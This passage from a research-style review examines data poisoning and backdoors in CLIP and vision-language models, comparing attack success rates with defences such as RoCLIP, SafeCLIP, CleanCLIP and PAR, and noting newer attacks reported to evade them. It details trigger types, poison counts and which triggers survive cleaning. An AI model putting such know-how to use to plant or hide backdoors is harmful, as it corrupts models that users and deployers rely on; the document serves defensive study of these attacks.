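The most informative comparison with CLIP would use the same image-caption pairs, poisoned examples and image encoder, but train the encoder by generating each caption word by word instead of matching captions to images. A linear probe could then test both encoders. Radford and colleagues began with caption prediction before they switched to matching, but they were studying efficiency. I found no poisoning experiment that makes this comparison.

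The loss gives some idea of what to expect. For an image $I$ and a caption $y$, the model learns

$$p(y\mid I)=\prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t\mid y_{<t}, I)$$

In a caption such as "muddy basketball in the long grass", the model can guess "the" from the words before it, but it needs the picture to predict "basketball". If an attacker pairs one dog photo with five captions that mention basketball, "basketball" is the only word the model needs the photo to predict in all five. As in CLIP, the captions would only need to name the concept, so there is no obvious reason for the attack to fail. How many pairs it would take is an open question.

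Some evidence comes from models that already combine an image encoder with a language model and can answer questions about pictures. *BackdoorVLM* (2025) fine-tuned two of them, LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on about 20,000 clean examples with a poison rate of roughly 1%, or about 200 examples. The planted behaviours included a fixed refusal and, closest to a CLIP misclassification, replacing one concept with another in the answer.

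| Trigger | Model | Fixed refusal | Wrong concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words in the question | LLaVA | 100% | 73.0% |
| Words in the question | Qwen | 99.9% | 77.5% |
| Small patch on the picture | LLaVA | 0% | 17.1% |
| Small patch on the picture | Qwen | 5.2% | 19.9% |
| Pattern blended over the whole picture | LLaVA | 97.3% | 70.2% |
| Pattern blended over the whole picture | Qwen | 64.3% | 36.3% |

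The patch had almost no effect. Even the 17.1% and 19.9% rates overstate it, because the same models gave the wrong concept 11.2% and 7.9% of the time without the patch. On CLIP, Bansal and colleagues' patch worked 95% of the time with 75 poisoned pairs. This difference is the best hint that generating text may make a small visual trigger harder to plant. However, the blended pattern often succeeded, so next-token training doesn't prevent an image from acting as a trigger.

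The comparison with CLIP is imperfect. Bansal and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 from scratch for 64 epochs, while *BackdoorVLM* briefly retrained large finished models whose image encoders are Vision Transformers. Huang and colleagues needed ten times as much poison for a patch on a Vision Transformer, even with the contrastive loss. LLaVA's image encoder is also a CLIP model, so the experiment can't show how poisoning affects an encoder trained only to generate captions.

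Many other attacks on such models assume a more powerful attacker. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (Lyu, 2025) describes two, TrojVLM and VLOOD, that plant backdoors in models that write text about images. *BackdoorVLM* classes both as attacks in which the attacker controls training and uses custom losses, so we can't use them to tell how many poisoned examples an attacker would need if the model were trained with an ordinary next-token loss.

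## What happens to the attack when the training objective is changed?

The attack usually fails when training stops pulling each image towards the caption that came with it, but usually survives when training keeps that pull and adds other terms to the loss. Most of this evidence comes from defences, which also help test why the attack works because each one changes part of the training and leaves the rest alone. They don't perfectly isolate the effect of the loss, because most of them also train on altered copies of the images and captions, and altering these can weaken the attack even when the loss stays the same.

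### Giving each image a different caption

Yang and colleagues based the RoCLIP training method on their observation that a model fits clean pairs sooner than poisoned ones. Early in training, the embedding of a deer photo with a false caption about trucks is still far from the embeddings of other captions about trucks.

RoCLIP takes advantage of this delay. It keeps a pool of captions about 2% the size of the dataset and replaces the oldest with captions from each new batch. The model trains with the ordinary contrastive loss except in every third epoch, when it pulls each image towards the most similar caption in the pool instead of the image's own caption. A clean deer photo usually gets another caption about deer, so the swap does little harm. The poisoned photo usually gets a caption that isn't about trucks, which interrupts the link to trucks that the model was learning in the ordinary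 epochs.

Yang and colleagues tested the RoCLIP defence by training models on one million pairs from CC3M. They attacked 16 photos in a single model, using 50 false captions for each, and planted a backdoor with 150 triggered images. Without a defence, the model gave 15 of the 16 photos (93.75%) the attacker's label, and the backdoor worked 78% of the time. With RoCLIP, two of the 16 photos (12.5%) got the attacker's label and the backdoor never worked.

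This suggests that the attack depends on the model meeting the same false pairing again and again. But RoCLIP also crops, flips, recolours and blurs the images, and swaps or deletes words in the captions. Yang and colleagues separated the two changes in a smaller test on 100,000 pairs:

| Training method | Targeted success | Backdoor success | Linear-probe accuracy, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 75% | 42.3% | 62.1% |
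| Altered images and captions only | 12.5% | 0.33% | 72.9% |
| Caption pool only | 0% | 0.67% | 60.1% |
| Both | 0% | 0% | 67.1% |

The pool worked on its own, so changing the pairing is enough to stop these attacks. It isn't necessary, though, because the alterations did almost as well while leaving every image with its own caption. The alterations probably work by changing details the model would otherwise memorise. For instance, a random crop can cut off a patch in the corner of a picture.

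RoCLIP lowers zero-shot accuracy, and the drop is larger when it changes the captions more often. On the ten classes of CIFAR-10, zero-shot accuracy was 34.9% for ordinary CLIP, 30.1% when RoCLIP changed the captions every third epoch and 21.3% when it did so every second epoch. The more frequent setting held the success rate of targeted attacks to 12.5% even when the attacker had poisoned 1% of the data. Linear-probe accuracy was 70.5% for ordinary CLIP, 78.9% for every third epoch and 69.7% for every second, so most of the damage is to the match between images and text. We would expect this from training on borrowed captions, which may get the subject right but miss the details of the picture.

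### Keeping doubtful pairs out of the image-text loss

The delay that RoCLIP relies on doesn't last long. Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman (2024) report in *Better Safe than Sorry* that when 0.01% of the data is poisoned, the poisoned pairs become inseparable from clean ones after a single epoch. In their RoCLIP work, they had already tried filtering the data by similarity, using knowledge of which pairs were poisoned to set the cut-off. Removing 75% of the poisoned pairs also removed 15.7% of the clean pairs at a poison rate of 0.005%, and 98.3% of them at a rate of 0.1%. Even at the lower rate, more than half of the targeted photos still got the attacker's label after filtering.

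SafeCLIP sorts the image-caption pairs before ordinary training starts. For the first five epochs, it uses a contrastive loss within each modality, which compares images only with images and captions only with captions. If an attacker has given a cat photo a caption about a plane, the photo moves towards other cat photos and the caption towards other captions about planes, and the loss does not pull the two together.

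SafeCLIP then trains for one epoch with the usual image-text loss at about a hundredth of the normal learning rate, which is just enough to connect large groups, such as cat photos and cat captions. Without this epoch, SafeCLIP classified 12.28% of the poisoned pairs as safe, compared with 0.09% after one epoch and 6.8% after two.

SafeCLIP then measures the similarity between each image and its caption. It models the scores as two overlapping bell curves, one for well-matched pairs and one for the rest, and labels a pair safe if it has more than a 90% probability of belonging to the first. On one million pairs, this put 11.4% of the data in the safe set and lowered the poison rate there from 0.05% to 0.000375%. SafeCLIP applies the image-text loss only to safe pairs, and continues to train on the other images and captions separately, within their own modalities. After every epoch, it re-sorts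 the data and enlarges the safe set by one percentage point.

On CC3M, the success rate of targeted attacks fell from 93.75% to 0%, and the success rates of four kinds of backdoor attack fell from between 58.3% and 100% to between 0% and 0.3%. ImageNet zero-shot accuracy was 18.2%, compared with 19.4% for ordinary CLIP, but average accuracy over ten test datasets rose by 0.9 points. RoCLIP's average fell by 9.7 points. The comparison puts RoCLIP at a disadvantage, since it trained for 24 epochs and the others for 48, because longer training makes RoCLIP easier to attack.

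SafeCLIP is weaker evidence about the cause than RoCLIP because it mainly removes poisoned pairs from the image-text loss, and a model trained with any objective would be safer without them. But the poisoned images and captions stay in the training data, and they do no harm as long as the model never learns to match them. When Yang and colleagues stopped training on the doubtful examples altogether, targeted attack success rose from 0% to 12.5%. They explain that training on the images and captions separately keeps pushing poisoned images away from their captions, which stops those pairs from entering the safe set later.

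Another argument for why CLIP is especially fragile is that a single pass over the poisoned pairs can be enough, while a supervised classifier needs several. This is hard to reconcile with the RoCLIP results, where the attack mostly failed even though the model trained on the poisoned pairs in two of every three epochs.

### Repairing a poisoned model

CleanCLIP, the method that Bansal and colleagues developed, starts from a finished model that already contains a backdoor and trains it further on clean pairs. The extra training combines the ordinary contrastive loss with a loss within each modality:

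$$\mathcal{L} = a\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{image-text}} + b\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{within}}$$

Here $a$ and $b$ set the weight of each part, and both are normally 1. The second part has one half for images and one for texts. The image half is

$$-\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(\langle z_j^I,\tilde z_j^I\rangle/\tau)}{\sum_{k=1}^{N}\exp(\langle z_j^I,\tilde z_k^I\rangle/\tau)}$$

where $\tilde z_j^I$ is the embedding of an altered copy of image $j$. Each image has to match its own copy better than the copies of the other images in the batch, and no caption enters the calculation. The text half does the same with captions and reworded captions.

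Bansal and colleagues tried each part alone and then both together on a model that had trained on 1,500 poisoned pairs. They used 100,000 clean pairs each time:

| Further training on clean pairs | Zero-shot accuracy | Attack success, patch trigger |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.06% | 99.94% |
| Image-text loss only | 18.49% | 99.8% |
| Within-modality loss only | 13.05% | 0.9% |
| Both | 18.10% | 10.46% |

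The within-modality loss removes the backdoor, but it also damages the model's ordinary ability to match images with text. Bansal and colleagues explain both effects in the same way. The backdoor is a link between a feature of the images and a word in the captions, and all such links decay when each encoder trains without reference to the other. The image-text loss then repairs the links that appear in the clean pairs, such as the one between photos of dogs and the word "dog". It doesn't repair the link between the trigger and "banana", because no clean pair contains the trigger. The trigger was also absent from clean data during the original training, but there its absence protected the backdoor.

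The embeddings moved as this account would predict. The similarity between a photo and its triggered copy was 0.19 in the poisoned model, 0.21 after training with the image-text loss alone, and about 0.72 after CleanCLIP. These figures are converted from distances in slides by Bansal, Singhi and colleagues.

The repair also worked on a stronger model, OpenAI's released CLIP, in which Bansal and colleagues had planted a backdoor. It reduced the backdoor's success from 94.6% to 17%, while accuracy fell from 58.4% to 57%. With less clean data, the patch still worked 53% of the time after training on 10,000 clean pairs and 50.32% after 50,000, although backdoors based on a faint overlay or slight warping nearly disappeared. The smaller sets also gave the model fewer weight updates, since the number of epochs stayed the same, so the amount of data may not fully explain why the patch survived.

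### Adding the same loss from the start

If a loss within each modality breaks the link, using it throughout the original training might prevent the link from forming. Bansal and colleagues tried this by pretraining with both losses on the poisoned data:

| Backdoor | Image-text loss only | Both losses |
|---|---|---|
| Patch | 99.94% | 90.72% |
| Faint overlay | 99.45% | 99.16% |
| Slight warping | 99.17% | 88.42% |
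| Patch on images with true captions | 83.58% | 0.01% |

The three backdoors with false captions survived. Yang and colleagues found something similar in a smaller test on 100,000 pairs, where the extra loss left backdoor success at 49% but cut targeted success from 75% to 25%. (Their later SafeCLIP paper cites this work as evidence that the extra loss can make an attack more successful, but the figures show no increase.)

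During poisoned pretraining, the image-text loss pulls triggered images towards captions about bananas in every epoch. The extra loss does nothing to oppose this, because it trains each image to match an altered copy of itself. The copy usually carries the trigger too, so recognising the trigger may even help. The same extra loss succeeds during a repair because no false pairs remain to rebuild the link between the trigger and the captions.

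The fourth backdoor differs because its pictures mostly show real bananas. The extra loss may help the model learn what bananas look like, so that it can match those pictures with their captions without relying on the trigger. The experiment didn't test this explanation.

Verma, Bhatt and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Backdoor Mitigation in Vision-Language Models Depends on the Pre-training Objective*, asked whether the original training objective affects how easily CleanCLIP can remove a backdoor. This matters because several newer versions of CLIP add a within-modality loss to improve accuracy. Verma and colleagues trained models on three million and six million pairs, 0.05% of them poisoned, using either the image-text loss alone or both losses. They chose models with similar starting accuracy, and all of the backdoors worked more than 99% of the time before cleaning.

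They then applied CleanCLIP with 100,000 clean pairs and tried many learning rates. They counted a model as clean only if the attack success rate fell to 5% or less, and recorded the best accuracy among the models that met this standard:

| Training pairs | Original objective | Accuracy before cleaning | Accuracy after cleaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 million | Image-text loss only | 16.00% | 16.49% |
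| 3 million | Both losses | 17.04% | 14.16% |
| 6 million | Image-text loss only | 23.76% | 24.04% |
| 6 million | Both losses | 23.86% | 13.05% |

The model lost no accuracy from cleaning when it had been trained only with the image-text loss, but the larger model trained with both losses lost about 45% of its accuracy. The gap was smaller when Verma and colleagues planted the backdoor by further training OpenAI's released model. Cleaning then removed 17% of the accuracy if the further training had used only the image-text loss, and 33% if it had used both losses.

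The plain contrastive objective, which is easy to poison, is also the easier one to clean. A likely reason is that training on a loss changes a model very little once the model already does well on it. The model with both losses was already trained to match images with altered copies, so more of that training would change it little. The same effect may explain why the image-text loss alone fails to clean an ordinary CLIP model, which already fits clean pairs well. Verma and colleagues didn't isolate this effect, and their batch sizes also differed, with 256 for one objective and 128 for the other.

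### Moving the model away from its poisoned state

If that explanation is right, a repair doesn't need a within-modality loss. It needs something that moves the model, followed by clean pairs that restore what should remain. Singh, Croce and Hein (2024), in *Perturb and Recover*, designed a repair on this principle, which they call PAR. They keep a frozen copy of the poisoned model and compare its embeddings with those of the model under repair. For images, the distance is

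$$S_I = 2 - \frac{2}{B}\sum_{n=1}^{B}\cos\left(z_n^I,\,z_n^{I,\text{old}}\right)$$

where $B$ is the number of pairs in the batch and $z_n^{I,\text{old}}$ is the embedding from the frozen copy. The distance $S_T$ for captions has the same form. The loss is then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{PAR}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CLIP}} - \tfrac{1}{2}\left(S_I + S_T\right)$$

Since training lowers the loss, the second term rewards the model for moving away from the old embeddings. Each distance drops out of the formula once it passes a set threshold, leaving only the ordinary contrastive loss on clean pairs. Singh and colleagues used about 250,000 clean pairs, 1/1,600 of the number OpenAI used to train CLIP. They could also use synthetic pictures and captions.

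PAR reduced the success rate of a standard patch backdoor from 99.2% to 6.3%, while CleanCLIP reduced it to 14.2%. For a faint noise overlay, PAR reduced the success rate to 0% and CleanCLIP to 19.5%. Both methods lowered zero-shot accuracy from about 57.5% to a little over 53%. Unlike CleanCLIP, PAR uses no within-modality contrastive loss, so that loss can't be essential to removing a backdoor.

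Singh and colleagues also question why the earlier repairs worked. CleanCLIP and RoCLIP both train on heavily altered copies of images, and the standard test triggers are made of random noise, which the alterations probably include. On two new triggers that didn't resemble the alterations, CleanCLIP left attack success rates of 62.3% and 42.4%, and RoCLIP left 82.0% and 59.1%. PAR left 18.1% on the second trigger. Giving the within-modality loss more weight didn't help against the first trigger, even when it reduced ordinary accuracy, whereas Bansal and colleagues had found that more weight steadily lowered the attack's success with their noise overlay.

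These results weaken the idea that CleanCLIP simply separates images from text. If it did, it should work about equally well on every trigger. They are weaker evidence about RoCLIP, because Singh and colleagues used it to clean a poisoned model, whereas Yang and colleagues had designed it for training from scratch. When used for cleaning, RoCLIP left even the standard patch backdoor working 75.1% of the time.

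Singh and colleagues also tested PAR on SigLIP, whose sigmoid loss scores each image-caption combination separately. That loss evidently doesn't prevent backdoors, at least when an attacker plants them after training.

Other repairs don't change the training objective. *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition* treats the backdoor as a separate component of the model's weights, estimates that component and subtracts it. This should work only if the backdoor is fairly separate from the rest of what the model has learned, which fits the finding that poisoned models do as well as clean ones on ordinary tests. In *Neural Antidote*, Kong, Fang and colleagues (2025) instead adjust prompts for each class. They argue that fine-tuning the whole model gives only marginal resistance to the newest attacks and often lowers accuracy, particularly when clean data is scarce.

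### Attacks that survive the defences

Several newer papers claim that their attacks get past these methods. Liang and colleagues (2024), in *BadCLIP*, report an attack success rate 45.3 percentage points higher than leading earlier attacks, even against the best defences of the time. According to Singh and colleagues, the attacker needs access to the model to design the trigger, which someone who only posts captioned pictures online would not have. *BadCLIP++* (2026) also claims that its backdoors persist.

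*ToxicTextCLIP* is more relevant to the question of a few bad captions, because its attacker needs no access to the victim's model. Its best captions worked on 23 of 24 photos (95.83%) and are also reported to succeed against RoCLIP, CleanCLIP and SafeCLIP. Yang and colleagues tested their defences with captions taken from the training data or with standard templates, so the near-zero attack success rates they found may be partly due to weaker captions.

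RoCLIP and SafeCLIP only partly remove the image-text pairing from training, so an attack that survives them may still depend on it. RoCLIP trains on the original pairs in at least half of its epochs. SafeCLIP gradually returns pairs classified as safe to the image-text loss, and after 64 epochs on one million pairs, this safe set contained 80% of the data. Any poisoned pair that gets through can pull its image towards the false caption as before.

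A stricter test would replace every image's caption in every epoch, but a model trained that way might match images with text too poorly to be useful. RoCLIP lost more than a third of its zero-shot accuracy on CIFAR-10 when it replaced every caption in every second epoch.
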